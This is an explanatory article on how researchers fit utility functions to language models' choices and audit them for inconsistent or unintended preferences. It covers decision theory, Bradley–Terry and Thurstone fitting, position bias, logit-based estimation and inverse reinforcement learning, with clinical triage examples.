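# Inferring an AI agent's utility function and auditing it for inconsistent or flawed preferences

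## What it means to say an AI agent has a utility function

A utility function assigns a number to each outcome an agent might bring about, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. Economists and philosophers developed the idea to describe human choice. Researchers now fit utility functions to AI agents, mainly language models, to find out which outcomes the agents' choices favour. They then audit the result for contradictions among the choices and for preferences that the agent's designers or users never intended. A preference here means a disposition to choose one outcome over another, and doesn't imply feeling or consciousness.

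Suppose a hospital uses a language model to read patients' records and flag those who may have a serious disease, and the model flags too many healthy people. Perhaps it gives too much weight to the danger of missing a case, and so flags people on weak evidence. Or perhaps it weighs missed cases and false alarms as the hospital would, but overestimates how likely the disease is. Either problem could produce the same list of flagged patients.

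A little arithmetic shows why. Let p be the probability that a patient is ill. Flagging her risks a false alarm, at an expected cost of (1 − p) × (cost of a false alarm). Leaving her unflagged risks a miss, at an expected cost of p × (cost of a miss). Flagging is therefore cheaper whenever

p > cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss).

*Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) gives an example in which a false alarm has a loss of 20, a miss has a loss of 80, and p is 0.30. Acting then has an expected loss of 14, and holding back has an expected loss of 24. The break-even probability is 0.20, but it drops to 1/11, or about 9%, if a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm. A model that correctly estimates a patient's chance of disease at 10% and treats a miss as ten times as bad will therefore flag her. A model that treats a miss as only four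 times as bad but overestimates her chance at 25% will also flag her. Flagging someone at 10% is not obviously a mistake, because, as *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026) points out, a low probability can still count as "high" risk if a miss is bad enough.

Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, apply this split to a real product that made the opposite kind of error. ChatGPT Health, a consumer tool released in early 2026, recognised only about 48% of clear emergencies in a test by Ramaswamy and colleagues, while sending about 10% of the other cases to the emergency department. Much of this failure seems to come from how the tool weighted missed emergencies against unnecessary referrals, which more medical training would not have fixed. The models that Yamin and colleagues examined,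 including the small one on which the tool reportedly ran, were very good at ranking patients by urgency (0.95 to 0.99 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing). When the researchers told the small model that a missed emergency was five or ten times as serious as an unnecessary referral, it caught roughly 50% more emergencies with no increase in unnecessary referrals.

### From preferences to numbers

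A utility function for an agent is any function u on outcomes for which u(x) > u(y) if and only if the agent prefers x to y, written x ≻ y. For a finite set of outcomes, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) explains that such a function exists exactly when the agent's preferences are complete and transitive. Completeness requires that for any two outcomes x and y, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them, written x ~ y. Transitivity requires that if x ≻ y and y ≻ z, then x ≻ z.

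If an agent's preferences have no gaps or loops, we can rank the outcomes from worst to best, possibly with ties, and number them in that order. If the agent instead prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, then u(A) would have to be greater than itself.

So far the numbers represent only a ranking. Suppose the flagging model prefers a right answer to a false alarm, and a false alarm to a missed disease. The numbers 2, 1, 0 represent this ranking, and so do 100, 99, 0. Averaging such numbers is meaningless. The Stanford Encyclopedia compares a pair of prospects with utilities 2 and 4 to a pair with utilities 0 and 5. At even odds the averages are 3 and 2.5, so the first pair looks better. Replacing the 5 with a 10 leaves the ranking unchanged but raises the second average to 5, so the second pair now looks better.

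Measuring strength takes gambles. Frank Ramsey, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, proposed finding the gamble between the best and worst outcomes that an agent treats as exactly as good as the one in the middle. Give a right answer the utility 1 and a missed disease the utility 0. Say the model is indifferent between a certain false alarm and a lottery L that yields a right answer with probability 0.9 and a missed disease with probability 0.1. The expected-utility property is the rule that a lottery is worth the average of its outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities:

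U(L) = E[U(o)] = 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9.

A false alarm must then have utility 0.9 as well. That is 0.1 less than the utility of a right answer, while a miss is 1 less, so a miss is ten times as bad. This ten-to-one ratio is what gave the break-even probability of one in eleven.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences fit this rule if and only if they satisfy completeness, transitivity and two further conditions. Continuity requires that for any outcome ranked between two others, some gamble between those two is exactly as good. Independence requires that mixing the same third prospect, at the same odds, into two options does not reverse the preference between them. People violate independence fairly often, for instance by choosing a sure prize over a slightly better gamble, then choosing the equivalent gamble when neither option is sure. Many theorists doubt that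 this is irrational, so an agent that violates independence is not necessarily malfunctioning, but no expected-utility function describes its choices.

Even a utility function that measures strength of preference has no natural zero or unit. Multiplying every utility by a positive constant and adding another constant leaves the preferences unchanged, just as Celsius and Fahrenheit describe the same temperatures. An auditor can therefore report that a model treats a miss as ten times as bad as a false alarm, but not that one model has a stronger preference against misses than another in absolute terms, because the two models' scales share no unit.

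In real decisions, an agent is rarely told the probabilities of the outcomes. Leonard Savage showed that if an agent's preferences are sufficiently orderly, they determine both a probability function, which represents its beliefs, and a utility function. However, his proof requires preferences over every possible assignment of outcomes to states of the world, including acts that nobody could perform, and an auditor of a diagnostic model has no such data. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) therefore ask the model for its probabilities and its decisions in separate conversations, then look for utilities that would explain the decisions given those probabilities. This method assumes that the model bases its decisions on the probabilities it reports. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) warns that a model may produce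 its answer without first arriving at that probability and applying a decision rule to it.

### Utility, reward and policy

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error from a numerical signal. The reward function r(s, a) gives the signal for taking action a in situation s. The agent's policy at any point in training is its rule for acting, which specifies a choice, or probabilities over choices, for every situation. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) contrasts engineers, who usually take the objective as given and compute a good policy, with economists, who observe behaviour and try to recover the objective behind it. An audit follows the economists' approach, starting from the policy and inferring a utility function.

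This function may not match the reward used in training. Suppose the hospital trained its model with one point for each right answer and none for either kind of error. Both errors score the same, so the break-even probability is one half. If the trained model still regularly flags patients it rates at 20%, then under the utility function that describes its choices, a miss is at least four times as bad as a false alarm. Language models can cause further confusion because developers often train them against a "reward model", a separate network trained to predict human ratings. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, caution against confusing the reward model with the language model's own values.

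### Stated and revealed preferences

A stated preference is what an agent says it prefers when the answer has no consequences, while a revealed preference is inferred from the agent's decisions. The distinction comes from the study of people, whose survey answers often differ from what they do. It is less clear for language models because researchers disagree about what counts as a decision.

Papers differ on which preferences they call stated and which they call revealed. Mazeika and colleagues ask a model which of two states of the world it would prefer, and call the answers stated preferences. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) also has a model choose between labelled options, but it measures the probability the model gives to each label and treats the result as revealed preference. In the diagnosis study by Yamin and colleagues, the model's diagnosis of a hypothetical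 patient counts as revealed, and the cost ratio it reports when asked directly counts as stated. The reported ratios fitted the models' diagnoses much worse than ratios estimated from the diagnoses themselves. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) calls general principles stated preferences and decisions in concrete scenarios revealed preferences.

No patient goes untreated and no money changes hands in any of these studies. Under a stricter usage, only choices that the agent has to carry out would count as "revealed" preferences. Under either usage, a finding about revealed preferences means little unless we know what the agent was doing when it revealed them.

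How we define a preference also affects whether an agent's preferences are complete. If a preference is only a disposition to choose, an agent that must always pick something has complete preferences. Most philosophers take a preference to be a judgement that explains the choice, and an agent may have no judgement about some pairs of options.

### Two readings of "has a utility function"

On the weaker reading, an agent has a utility function if it chooses as if it were maximising one. The function summarises the agent's behaviour, whatever produces it. For example, a programmer could write a diagnostic tool with a single line of code that flags every patient whose probability of disease is above one in eleven. A utility function that treats a missed disease as ten times as bad as a false alarm would describe the tool's choices perfectly, even though the tool contains no representation of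 how bad a missed disease is.

The stronger reading is that something inside the agent represents the value of outcomes and guides its actions. Okasha (2015), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, observes that philosophers usually regard utilities as psychologically real, while economists usually regard them as mere representations of preferences. He thinks the realist view is better for describing how agents actually decide.

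Mazeika and colleagues hold the stronger view of language models. They found that the choices of larger models contradicted one another less often, and they argue that these models have internal structures through which they rank outcomes and choose. Consistency alone doesn't establish this, because the theorems above show only that orderly preferences can be represented by a utility function, and the one-line diagnostic tool is also perfectly orderly. Consistent choices are still informative, since nothing about a language model's design forces it to be consistent. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* therefore treats the theorems' conditions as restrictions to test.

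Changing one component and checking whether the others stay fixed gives better evidence. If a model combines a belief with a separate set of costs, correcting the belief should not change the costs. But when Yamin and colleagues gave models the true probability of disease, the implied costs changed too, and predictions that held them fixed correlated weakly and negatively (−0.26) with the actual improvement. When the researchers instead told the models to adopt new costs, predicted and actual improvements correlated at 0.91, provided the predictions used the costs the models actually adopted rather than those requested. Separating beliefs from costs is therefore useful for some purposes but fails for others, and the researchers claim only to describe observable behaviour.

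An auditor can rely on a summary of behaviour for cases like the ones it summarises. But only the stronger reading gives the auditor a reason, before testing, to expect the same preferences in a quite different task.

### Three kinds of fault

An audit may find that an agent's preferences are inconsistent, meaning that no utility function fits its choices, even allowing for random error. The clearest example is a preference cycle, in which an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. If it acts on each preference, it will pay a little for each trade around the cycle and end up with the option it started with and less money.

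An audit may instead find a utility function that fits the agent's behavior well but that nobody wanted. This is a flawed preference, and checking for contradictions will not expose it because there are none. Identifying the flaw requires a statement of what the designers or users intended. In triage, no single cost ratio is correct for everyone. Yamin and colleagues note in their triage study that a crowded city emergency department and a remote clinic may reasonably want different ratios.

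An auditor can also infer the wrong utility function from sound behaviour. Suppose a flagging model uses a laboratory result to correctly estimate a patient's risk at 25%, while the auditor misses the result and estimates 5%. The model flags her, as it should if a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm, but the auditor concludes that it treats a miss as at least nineteen times as bad. Forced choices can also mislead an auditor. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, consider a person who must pick between options that she cannot compare. She may pick at random and reverse herself the next time, and a machine that is learning her preferences will take her for irrational. An auditor who allows a model only the answers "A" and "B" can make the same mistake.

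ChatGPT Health shows how hard it is to tell a flawed preference from an inconsistent one. Its reluctance to refer patients looks like a flawed preference. But its underlying model's probabilities should have let it catch more emergencies at the same rate of false alarms, and a single cost ratio cannot explain that shortfall. Yamin and colleagues suggest that the tool may not follow one consistent utility function. However, they had no access to the version that Ramaswamy and colleagues tested, or to its hidden instructions, so the product may have used different probabilities from those they took from the underlying model.

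An audit that keeps these possibilities apart proceeds roughly as follows.

1. List the outcomes that matter, and write down how the designers and users want the agent to weigh them.
2. Collect choices by asking the agent and by watching it act, varying the order and wording of the options.
3. Where outcomes are uncertain, ask for the agent's probabilities in a separate conversation.
4. Fit a utility function, using a random utility model, which allows for occasional errors.
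5. Test the choices for contradictions.
6. Compare the fitted function with the intended one, and use explanations of the agent's behaviour to look for preferences that nobody thought to ask about.
7. Rule out bugs, meaning causes of bad choices other than preferences, such as false beliefs or poor planning.
8. Check the function against choices held back from the fitting, and against behaviour in other kinds of task.
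9. Correct any flawed preference and repeat the tests.

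## Asking an agent to choose and fitting a utility function to its answers

The usual way to infer a language model's utility function is to show the model two outcomes at a time, ask which it prefers, and assign the outcomes numbers that reproduce its answers. Mazeika and colleagues label the two outcomes A and B and tell the model to reply with only the letter. A few thousand answers can place hundreds of outcomes on a single scale, though each outcome's position depends partly on decisions the auditor makes before asking any questions.

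### Which outcomes to compare

The fitted function will cover only the outcomes on the auditor's list. Mazeika and colleagues used 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak, a 10% fall in global poverty, and an asteroid strike. A list this broad can reveal preferences that nobody thought to ask about, but the descriptions are vague. A model's choice between a horse and a furnished apartment in New York depends on what it assumes it could do with either, so the fitted utilities reflect those assumptions as well as the descriptions.

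*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* instead offers only investment portfolios, each defined by its expected return and its standard deviation (a measure of risk). Because these two numbers define each option, researchers can fit a formula for how a model trades off return against risk. An auditor of the hospital's flagging model could do something similar by asking it to choose between one missed disease and five false alarms, then ten, then twenty.

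Outcomes that vary in quantity also provide an easy check on the fitted utilities. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) included outcomes in which different numbers of people or animals are saved, and checked whether the fitted utility rose with the number. If it doesn't, either the model's choices didn't depend on the numbers or the fitting went wrong.

The ranked items can be values instead of outcomes. In a post on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, a researcher who gives his name as Tim ranked 3,302 values for each of several models. He used an existing set of 43,960 chat questions that each set two values against each other, and counted each response as a contest won by the value it expressed more strongly. That gives about 27 contests per value, which is few. He also warns that labels such as "legal justice" are hard to interpret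 without reading the questions behind them.

### Forced choice or a neutral option

A forced choice makes the model answer "A" or "B" even if it has no preference or the question leaves out information it needs. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this matters, using 24 language models and 16 values, such as truthfulness, privacy and creativity, which other researchers had drawn from principles published by Anthropic and OpenAI.

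They ranked the values twice for each model. For the stated ranking, they asked the model which of two values should take priority, covering every pair in five different wordings. For the revealed ranking, the model chose between two actions in each of 3,000 dilemmas, in which it might be an AI system monitoring a clinical trial, for example. Each action was labeled with the values that supported it, and choosing the action counted as a win for those values. The dilemmas were hypothetical, so "revealed" is used here in its looser sense.

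Mahajan and colleagues then varied the permitted answers. One protocol required the model to choose one of the two options, while the other also let it answer that they were equal or that it depended. They used Spearman's rank correlation to measure how well the rankings from the two protocols agreed. This correlation is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and negative for opposed ones.

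| Stated questions | Dilemmas | Agreement between the two rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | Forced choice | Very different from model to model; about 0.2 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| Neutral answers allowed | Forced choice | Markedly higher across models; about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| Neutral answers allowed | Neutral answers allowed | Near zero or negative for many models |

On the stated questions, 48.2% to 100% of each model's responses were neutral. The models differed more on the dilemmas. Llama 3.1 and Llama 4 mostly still picked a side, Gemma 3 4B answered "equal" about 70% of the time, and the 8B Mistral models gave a neutral answer to nearly every dilemma.

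The researchers discarded neutral answers before ranking the values, which explains much of the pattern. When only the stated questions allowed neutrality, this removed the comparisons on which the model had no firm view, and the rest matched its decisions better. When the dilemmas allowed neutrality too, too few decisive answers were left to rank 16 values reliably, so the near-zero correlations don't show that the models' principles conflict with their decisions. The correlation between capability and agreement also depended on the protocol. Across the 16 models with a score on a general capability index, it was −0.2, 0.58 or −0.04, in the order of the table's rows, and only the second was statistically significant.

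It is safer to ask both ways and report how often the model declines to choose. An answer of "equal" can count in the fit as half a win for each option. But "it depends" may mean that the question omits a deciding fact, in which case the question should be asked again with that fact added.

### Order and repetition

Language models often favour an option because of its position or label. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) examines 27 runs in which language models chose between two texts. They chose the first-listed text 11% to 92% of the time, depending on the run, and in the median run the order decided 40% of the items. The bias also varied within a single model. GPT-3.5 made the same comparison of film summaries twice in one day and chose the first-listed text 11% of the time in one run and 49% in the other.

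*AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) found equally large order effects when 20 models chose which of two questions to answer or which of two professional tasks to do. Llama 3.3 70B favoured the first of two professional tasks by 257 to 1. Mistral Large favoured the second of two questions by about 4 to 1, but the first of two professional tasks by about 62 to 1, so an auditor has to measure a model's bias separately for each kind of choice. Models that reason before answering had smaller biases, with an average on the professional tasks equivalent to odds of about 1.8 to 1, compared with 11 to 1 for the others.

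An auditor should therefore present each pair in both orders. This also cancels any bias toward the letter A or B, because each outcome appears once under each letter.

The auditor also has to decide how many times to ask. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and draws a token at random, with higher-scoring tokens more likely. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. Mazeika and colleagues ran each prompt ten times at temperature 1. Ten answers give only a rough estimate, because the standard error is 16 percentage points for a model that picks each option half the time. Mahajan and colleagues set the temperature to 0, at which a model almost always repeats its top-scoring answer. This makes the results easy to reproduce, but a preference of 51% looks the same as one of 99%.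 An auditor who can read the logits doesn't need to repeat the question.

### Hypothetical choices, real tasks and refusals

Most of these questions are hypothetical. Wang and colleagues instead use "revealed preference" in the stricter sense, which requires the model to do what it chose. It writes its choice on the first line and then answers the question, sorts the list of words or starts the professional task. To save money, they cut the professional tasks off after 300 tokens, without telling the model. Testing all 20 models cost about $800.

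They compare this design to experiments that give people a reason to choose truthfully by paying them according to their choices. But the comparison holds only if it matters to the model which task it does, which the experiments are partly meant to find out. A more modest advantage of the design is that the model is choosing what it will actually do next.

Some responses name neither option. Zhou and Ackerman split each response they could not interpret into half a vote for each option, while *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* drops such responses when it estimates preferences from sampled choices. Suppose a model answers "A" 60 times, "B" 20 times and refuses 20 times. Dropping the refusals gives A 75% of the vote, and splitting them gives it 70%. The difference grows if refusals cluster on one topic. If a model refuses most choices between human lives, splitting the refusals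 will make those outcomes look nearly equal in value, while dropping them will make the ranking depend on a few unusual answers.

An answer can also be missing for reasons other than refusal. Llama 3.1 70B put about a quarter of its probability on tokens other than the permitted letters, and some models begin their answers with a formatting character such as an asterisk.

### Turning choices into utilities

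No utility function can reproduce answers that vary from one occasion to the next if it has to predict each of them exactly. A random utility model instead predicts how often the agent will choose each option. The simplest in common use is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each outcome a utility u and sets

P(A ≻ B) = e^u(A) / (e^u(A) + e^u(B)).

Some papers write the same formula in terms of a positive strength for each outcome, as *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025) does. An outcome with strength 3 then beats one with strength 1 three times out of four. Utility is the natural logarithm of strength, so the model is easiest to use in log-odds:

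ln [P(A ≻ B) / P(B ≻ A)] = u(A) − u(B).

If an agent chooses one option over another 75% of the time, the odds are 3 to 1 and the utility gap is ln 3, or about 1.10. Equal utilities give even odds.

Mazeika and colleagues use a Thurstone model, in which the utility of each outcome fluctuates. On any occasion the agent draws a utility for A from a normal distribution with mean μ(A) and variance σ²(A), draws one for B in the same way, and picks the higher. It follows that

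P(A ≻ B) = Φ( (μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(σ²(A) + σ²(B)) ),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. The mean serves as the outcome's utility. The variance allows for outcomes that the agent judges erratically. If all the variances are equal, the two models give almost the same predictions.

Researchers usually fit either model by maximum likelihood, which means finding the utilities that make the observed answers most probable. If w(A,B) is the number of times the agent chose A over B, a computer adjusts the utilities to maximise

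Σ [ w(A,B) ln P(A ≻ B) + w(B,A) ln P(B ≻ A) ],

where the sum runs over all the pairs that the auditor asked about. For Bradley–Terry, the best fit is the one at which each outcome's predicted total of wins equals its actual total.

Fitting utilities this way has two common difficulties. If an outcome wins every comparison, raising its utility always improves the fit, so the best estimate is infinite. Wang and colleagues prevent this by penalising large utilities, but the largest gaps between outcomes then depend partly on the penalty. The formula also treats all answers as independent. Any quirk in a prompt's wording affects every answer to it, so an auditor who counts ten answers to the same prompt as ten separate pieces of evidence will be overconfident.

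### What the scale means

A fitted utility function, like any other, has no natural zero or unit. Researchers often set the average utility to 0. In the Thurstone model, doubling every mean and every standard deviation doesn't change any of the probabilities. The Bradley–Terry model sets an arbitrary unit by fixing the amount of noise, so a gap of one unit always means odds of e to 1 (about 2.7 to 1) in favor of the option with higher utility.

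The fitted numbers therefore measure utility in units of the agent's own randomness. Suppose a model that answers with a single letter prefers A to B 75% of the time at temperature 1. At temperature 0.5, its log-odds double and it chooses A 90% of the time. The fitted utility gap between A and B also doubles, though only a sampling setting has changed. The gap measures how reliably the agent picks one outcome over another, whereas von Neumann and Morgenstern's gambles measure how much better the agent treats that outcome as being. An auditor has to check whether the two measures agree.

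Score gaps are also meaningless between groups of outcomes that no comparison connects. Wang and colleagues sorted their questions into ten categories, numbered the questions within each category, and compared only questions with the same number, which produced 20 separate groups of ten. Adding 5 to every score in one group would not change any prediction, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that only their penalty on large scores determines how the groups line up. They therefore measure the consistency and strength of preferences within the groups.

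### A worked example with three outcomes

Suppose an agent chooses A over B 75% of the time, and B over C 75% of the time. In a Bradley–Terry model, each of these utility gaps is ln 3, so the gap between A and C should be 2 ln 3, or ln 9. The model therefore predicts that the agent will choose A over C at odds of 9 to 1, or 90% of the time. A Thurstone model with equal variances predicts 91%.

Now suppose the agent chooses A over C only 60% of the time. It still ranks A above B and B above C, so there is no preference cycle, but the utility gaps don't add up. The direct comparison gives a gap of 0.41 between A and C, while adding the A–B and B–C gaps gives 2.20. With equal numbers of answers for each pair, the best-fitting Bradley–Terry utilities predict 62% for A over B, 62% for B over C and 73% for A over C, none of which matches the observed rate.

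The Thurstone model is more flexible because its variances can differ, but it cannot fit the result either. If A beats B 75% of the time and B beats C 75% of the time, the model implies that A beats C at least 75% of the time, whatever the variances.

An auditor should first rule out chance. With ten answers per pair, the discrepancy is only about 1.5 standard errors, which is unremarkable, but with a hundred it is about 4.7. If chance doesn't explain the discrepancy, the value the agent puts on an outcome probably depends on the alternative it is compared with. For example, A and B may differ mainly in price, as may B and C, while the choice between A and C brings up another consideration. The auditor could still report the ranking, but should not report that A is some number of times further from C than from B.

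### Separating preference from position

The same arithmetic can remove position bias. Suppose an agent picks A 95% of the time when A comes first, and 55% of the time when A comes second. The simple average is 75%. A better estimate comes from assuming that the first position adds a constant b to the log-odds of whichever option occupies it. With g for the utility gap u(A) − u(B),

- when A comes first, g + b = ln (0.95 / 0.05) = 2.94
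- when A comes second, g − b = ln (0.55 / 0.45) = 0.20.

Adding the equations and halving gives g = 1.57, and subtracting them and halving gives b = 1.37. Without the position bias, the agent would choose A about 83% of the time. Because of this bias, it would choose the first of two equally good options about 80% of the time.

Averaging the percentages understates the preference because probabilities can't exceed 100%. When A came first, its share was already close to that limit, so the first position could add only a little. When B came first, the position took much more away from A's share. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *OSCAR*, calculated the size of this effect for language models that judge the quality of texts, where the mathematics is the same. Let D be the probability of picking the first of two equally good options minus the probability of picking the second. For options that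 are close in value, averaging over both orders multiplies the apparent gap between them by about 1 − D². A model that picks the first of two equal options 90% of the time has D = 0.8, so its preferences between close options look only about 36% as strong as they are.

Liu and colleagues checked the formula on real judges by estimating the bias from one set of prompts and the shrinkage from another. Across 15 judges, the predicted and observed shrinkage correlated at 0.99 on a logarithmic scale. Across four datasets, adding terms for position reduced the error in predicting new judgments by 14% to 23%.

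Averaging shrinks small gaps proportionally more than large ones, which changes the ratios between them. Shrinking every gap by the same factor would change only the unit, which is arbitrary. For the model that picks the first of two equals 90% of the time, a true gap of 1 appears as 0.39 and a true gap of 4 appears as 2.56, so a four-to-one ratio becomes more than six to one. Averaging can also make a model with a strong position bias seem to have weaker preferences than a less biased model with the same preferences.

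In the extreme case, an agent always picks the first option. It picks A 100% of the time when A comes first and 0% when A comes second, which averages to 50%, as if it were indifferent. Averaging log-odds instead doesn't help, because they are infinite in both orders. The agent may have no preference or one weaker than its bias, and we can't tell which from its choices.

| Picks A when first | Picks A when second | Simple average | With position bias removed |
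|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 55% | 75% | 83% |
| 99.9% | 1% | 50% | 76% |
| 100% | 0% | 50% | Cannot be determined |

The agent in the second row has a clear preference for A. But in ten samples of each order, it would usually pick the first option every time, like the agent in the third row. More samples, or the logits, would distinguish the two agents.

Mazeika and colleagues propose a more favourable explanation, that a model always picks "A" to express indifference when the prompt doesn't allow it to say so. GPT-4o answered "A" in both orders when choosing between $3,000 and a car. It consistently chose the money when they raised the sum to $10,000, and the car when they cut it to $1,000. They found that utility functions predicted held-out choices much better after they averaged the answers over both orders, which turns such cases into 50–50 ties.

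This shows that a model with a strong position bias can still have orderly preferences, but not that it is indifferent whenever it answers "A" in both orders. A model with a constant bias towards "A" would produce the same pattern, because it would choose by position when the utility gap was smaller than the bias and by outcome otherwise. If GPT-4o has such a bias, it may somewhat prefer the car to $3,000. Averaging over the two orders would improve the predictions under either explanation, since it removes most of the bias. A better test would be to compare the probabilities of the two letters in both orders, because a truly indifferent model should favour "A" by the same amount each time.

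An auditor can estimate order bias only from comparisons that distinguish it from preference. If every question lists a sum of money first and an object second, a preference for money and a habit of picking the first option will produce identical answers. *DIAL* (2026), which fits a separate order term for each model, states that the two can be separated unless some assignment of utilities could reproduce the effect of order across every question asked. Presenting one pair in both orders is enough to rule this out.

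The same equation can include terms for other nuisance factors. Tim added one for questions phrased to favour one of the two values, and Liu and colleagues added terms for a text's length and for whether a model from the judge's own family wrote it.

### Reading utilities from logits

*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* avoids sampling where it can. When a model answers with a single letter, the standard rule for turning logits z into probabilities at temperature τ gives

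ln [P("A") / P("B")] = (z("A") − z("B")) / τ.

This has the same form as Bradley–Terry, with logits in place of utilities. The study proves that the rule is equivalent to adding random noise from a particular distribution to each logit and choosing the token with the highest total, which makes it an exact random utility model. A researcher with access to a model's internals can read the logits after running the prompt once, and can use them to tell a 99% preference from a 99.99% one, which is not possible with ten samples.

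The method works only if the model's developer has released its weights or exposes its token probabilities, and the study used repeated sampling for most commercial models. The model must also answer in one token, without reasoning first.

A deeper problem is that the equivalence holds for any logits, even those of a model that scores "A" highest in every prompt. The logit is a utility for writing the letter "A" in a particular context, and it may not reflect the value of the outcome labelled A. The study tested this by offering models two identical portfolios. These must have equal utility, so the two letters should be equally likely. On an index where 1 means equal probabilities and 0 means that one letter gets all the probability, Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.836, but Qwen 3 14B scored 0.001 and Gemma 4 31B scored 0.000. Reading the raw logits of Qwen and Gemma as utilities for the portfolios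 would therefore imply a very strong preference between identical options.

The study therefore presents each pair of portfolios a second time with the labels swapped and takes half the difference between the two logit gaps, as in the correction above. *Who can we trust?* (2026) notes the same problem when a model's probabilities are used directly in a Bradley–Terry fit. The probability that A beats B in one order and the probability that B beats A in the other should sum to 1, but they often don't because of position bias.

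With the bias removed, the researchers fitted a formula instead of a separate utility for each of the 170 portfolios:

V = μ − β(σ² + μ²),

where μ is now the expected return, σ is the standard deviation and β measures aversion to risk. A second parameter, κ, converts this utility into logits. The largest estimate of κ, for Gemma 4 31B, was about forty times the smallest, for Llama 3.1 8B. The same difference in utility thus produces very different logit gaps in the two models, and comparing their raw logits would be a mistake.

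The arbitrary unit cancels out of β, so β can be compared between models. It ranged from about 0.003 for Qwen 3 8B to 0.011 for Ministral 3 8B. The formula implies that an agent with β above 0.0053 prefers a portfolio with an 8% return and a 15% standard deviation to one with a 12% return and a 30% standard deviation. Ministral should therefore choose the safer portfolio and Qwen the riskier one.

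### The procedure of Mazeika and colleagues

Mazeika and colleagues combined most of these choices in a procedure that others have since copied or adapted. They applied it to 23 language models (18 open-source and 5 proprietary), the newest of which date from late 2024. Their 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs. Collecting ten answers in each order for every pair would require about 2.5 million answers per model, so they asked about only some of the pairs, choosing them as they went along.

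1. They drew a random set of pairs in which every outcome appeared equally often.
2. They put these pairs to the model in both orders, sampled its answers, and took the share of answers that favoured each outcome.
3. They fitted a Thurstone model to these shares, which gave each outcome a mean and a variance.
4. Among the pairs not yet asked about, they looked for those whose fitted means were close together and whose outcomes had so far appeared in few comparisons.
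5. They asked the model about a batch of these pairs, added the answers to the data, fitted the Thurstone model again, and repeated the last two steps for a set number of rounds.

Questions about close pairs are informative because the answers are hard to predict. In a Bradley–Terry model, the information an answer gives about a utility gap is proportional to P(1 − P). This is 0.25 for an even choice and 0.0475 for a 95% preference, so an answer about the even pair gives about five times as much information. Mazeika and colleagues report that their method predicted choices more accurately than choosing pairs at random, using the same number of questions.

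They also describe an optional step before the final fit, in which the fitted model fills in answers for pairs that nobody asked about, wherever it is confident. These answers are predictions, so an auditor should not count them as evidence that the function fits.

To see whether superficial details affected the results, the researchers repeated the procedure with GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. They translated the questions into six other languages, introduced typing errors, reworded the request, changed the labels, and placed the questions after long stretches of software code. The fitted utilities correlated strongly across all these versions. Changing the temperature barely changed the mean utilities, with correlations above 0.99. But these correlations cover a whole list of outcomes, and a list that runs from an asteroid strike to $500,000 will keep much the same order even if many neighbouring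 outcomes change places.

Adaptive selection concentrates its questions on neighbouring outcomes, where the other problems are also worst. Position bias has the most influence when two options are nearly equal, and averaging over both orders shrinks small gaps the most. An auditor who selects pairs this way should therefore include a position term in the fit and set aside a random sample of pairs for testing before selection begins. Zhou and Ackerman held back 5% of all pairs for testing and chose questions adaptively from the rest.

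## Inferring preferences from what an agent does

When an auditor asks an agent to choose between two described outcomes, the auditor knows what the agent is comparing. An action taken in the middle of a task is harder to interpret. Suppose the hospital lets its model order tests as well as flag patients, and the model discharges someone without a blood test. The model may put little value on catching a rare disease, or it may have believed the test would come back negative, failed to consider what it could do with the result, or slipped. Utility, beliefs, planning and error all affect the action, so an auditor who wants to isolate the utility has to assume or measure the rest.

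### Inverse reinforcement learning

Inverse reinforcement learning works backwards from an agent's policy to a reward function that would explain it. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, studied the problem for an agent that always acts optimally. They assume that the observer knows the possible situations, the actions available, and the probability that each action leads from one situation to another. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes a reward t steps away count γ^t times as much as the same reward now. The value of taking action a in situation s is then

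Q(s, a) = E[ r + γV(s′) ],

where r is the immediate reward, s′ is the next situation and V(s′) is the value of continuing optimally from there.

If the agent is optimal, no other action has a higher Q than the one it takes, so each alternative gives the observer an inequality that the rewards must satisfy. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (Krishnamurthy, 2025) shows that these inequalities are linear in the unknown rewards, so a computer can quickly check whether a proposed reward function fits.

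A reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour, because every action then has a value of zero and is equally good. This is an example of what Ng and Russell call degeneracy, where a large set of reward functions makes the observed policy optimal. The zero reward is easy to exclude by hand, but others are not. If the hospital's model orders a blood test before every diagnosis, it may be maximising a reward for correct diagnoses, a reward for each test, or one that penalises any diagnosis without a test. These rewards would lead to different behaviour if the hospital bought a scanner that made the blood test redundant.

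This ambiguity undermines a main reason for inferring rewards. As *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) explains, a reward function can remain useful when the situation changes somewhat, for example when new states appear. But if several reward functions explain the old behaviour equally well, the observer doesn't know which one to use in the new situation.

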